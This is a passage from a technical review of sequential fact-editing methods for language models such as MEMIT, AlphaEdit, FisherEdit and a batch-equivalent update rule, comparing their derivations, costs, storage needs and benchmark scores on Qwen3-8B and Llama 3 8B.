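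Estimating F took 18 minutes, while AlphaEdit's preparation took almost 11 hours. Each later batch was about 9% slower. The importance of the weights stayed fairly stable during 1,000 edits, and re-estimating it after every batch did not improve the scores.

Longer sequences of edits would require more computation. Because each row of W has its own penalties, the editor solves a separate system for each row, with one equation for every current and earlier key. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits multiplies one part of the computation by about 100 and another by about 1,000. FisherEdit's tests stop at about 1,000 edits, before the added computation becomes a serious problem.

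According to *FisherEdit*, CrispEdit also uses the model's sensitivity instead of its keys, but it blocks changes in sensitive directions rather than penalising them.

### Matching the all-at-once solution

Editing 10,000 facts into a model works when they are solved for jointly but fails when each is a separate edit. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues show that an editor can receive facts one at a time and, after each one, still have the joint solution for all the facts received so far.

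Their derivation needs two running sums. For the first j facts, with residuals measured on the original model, let

A_j = λ1Σkkᵀ + λ2C,  B_j = λ1Σrkᵀ

MEMIT's joint solution for these facts is Δ_j = B_jA_j⁻¹, or Δ_jA_j = B_j. A new fact with key k and residual r adds λ1kkᵀ to A and λ1rkᵀ to B, so

Δ_{j+1}A_{j+1} = Δ_jA_j + λ1rkᵀ = Δ_j(A_{j+1} − λ1kkᵀ) + λ1rkᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of A_{j+1} and adding the original weights gives

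W_{j+1} = W_j + λ1(r − Δ_jk)kᵀA_{j+1}⁻¹

A history term uses the same matrix A but has only r in the bracket. The extra part, Δ_jk, is what earlier edits have already added to the output for this key, so subtracting it leaves only the part of the residual that still has to be added.

Batch-equivalent editing also differs in its source of r. It takes k and r from the original model, so drift from earlier edits does not change the target, whereas with a history term it does.

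In the earlier example of a layer with one input, the first three edits with a history term add 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. In the batch-equivalent version, the first edit still adds 1/2, but the second adds only (1 − 1/2)/3 = 1/6 and the third adds only (1 − 2/3)/4 = 1/12.

Liu and colleagues also multiply Δ_jk by a factor between 0 and 1, which gives a range of editors between the two. They derive a version for AlphaEdit that includes its projector.

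MEMIT in this form was the best joint solution. After it made 10,000 single CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the model gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edited facts under the top-prediction rule, but for only 49.0% of paraphrased prompts (generalisation). Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and specificity, which measures how well neighbouring facts are preserved, fell from 11.3 to 8.8.

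Rounding errors determine how much of this protection an editor achieves in practice. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same solution on Qwen3-8B.

| Computation | Success after 2,000 edits | Success after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Joint solve for all facts | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Solve from the running sums A and B each time | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Invert A each time, but update W step by step | 96.9 | 88.2 |
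| Update both the inverse and W step by step | 95.3 | 81.2 |

The step-by-step version in the last row took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. About 8 of the 9 hours were spent finding keys and values. Solving from the sums after every edit would add roughly the 8 to 10 hours that other editors spend inverting matrices, which would remove most of the speed advantage. But since k and r do not depend on earlier edits, an editor could keep adding to A and B and solve only when someone needs an updated model.

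The equivalence is exact for one layer, or for several layers that the editor treats as separate problems, as Liu and colleagues do in their main experiments. In MEMIT's usual procedure, however, editing one layer changes the keys in the next. The running sums for later layers would still contain keys and residuals from the original model, so the result may differ from a joint solve. Liu and colleagues report that the method still performs well in this case and sometimes outperforms the joint solve. This can happen because minimizing the errors in the joint objective does not guarantee the best answers from the model.

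### What the editors store and recompute

The table shows what each editor keeps for every edited layer, besides the current weights.

| Editor | Stores | Recomputes | Longest test of editing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit | C plus the sum of earlier keys, and P | One large inverse per edit; P every 1,000 edits | 10,000 single edits, top prediction |
| EvoEdit | P | A small solve and a new P per batch | 10,000 in batches of 100, comparison |
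| AlphaEdit+ | P, the excluded directions and every earlier key | Several large solves per batch | 1,000 or fewer, top prediction |
| ENCORE | C and the original weights | One large inverse per batch | 10,000 in batches of 100, comparison |
| FisherEdit | F and every earlier key | One solve per row of W, growing with the history | About 1,000 in batches of 100, comparison |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | A, B and the original weights | One large inverse per solve | 10,000 single edits, top prediction |

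Storage is rarely a problem. In each layer of Llama 3 8B, a matrix the size of C takes 0.8 gigabytes, the original weights take 0.2 gigabytes, and 10,000 separate keys would take less than 0.6 gigabytes. AlphaEdit+ and FisherEdit have to store the keys separately because their formulas use them one by one. The other editors can accumulate the keys in a matrix of fixed size.

EvoEdit's 98.3 and BetaEdit's 73.2 on Llama 3 8B should not be read as a 25-point lead, because the test conditions differed, as the last column shows. EvoEdit was scored with the easier comparison rule after changing the weights 100 times, whereas BetaEdit was scored with the top-prediction rule after 10,000 changes. Batch-equivalent MEMIT was tested with the same rule and number of edits as BetaEdit, but its 91.3 comes from a different model.

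These tests also provide little evidence about how the editors handle facts that change more than once. After EvoEdit blocks further changes along a key's direction, a second edit to the same subject can have almost no effect, and the same happens in BetaEdit after its next refresh. Batch-equivalent editing weights the outdated fact and its replacement equally, so its result falls between the two. It could avoid this by subtracting the outdated fact's contribution from A and B before adding the new one, if it has kept the outdated fact's key and residual. AlphaEdit+ comes closest to handling such a change by design, because it stops protecting an earlier key when a new one matches it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets do not control how closely successive edits are related.
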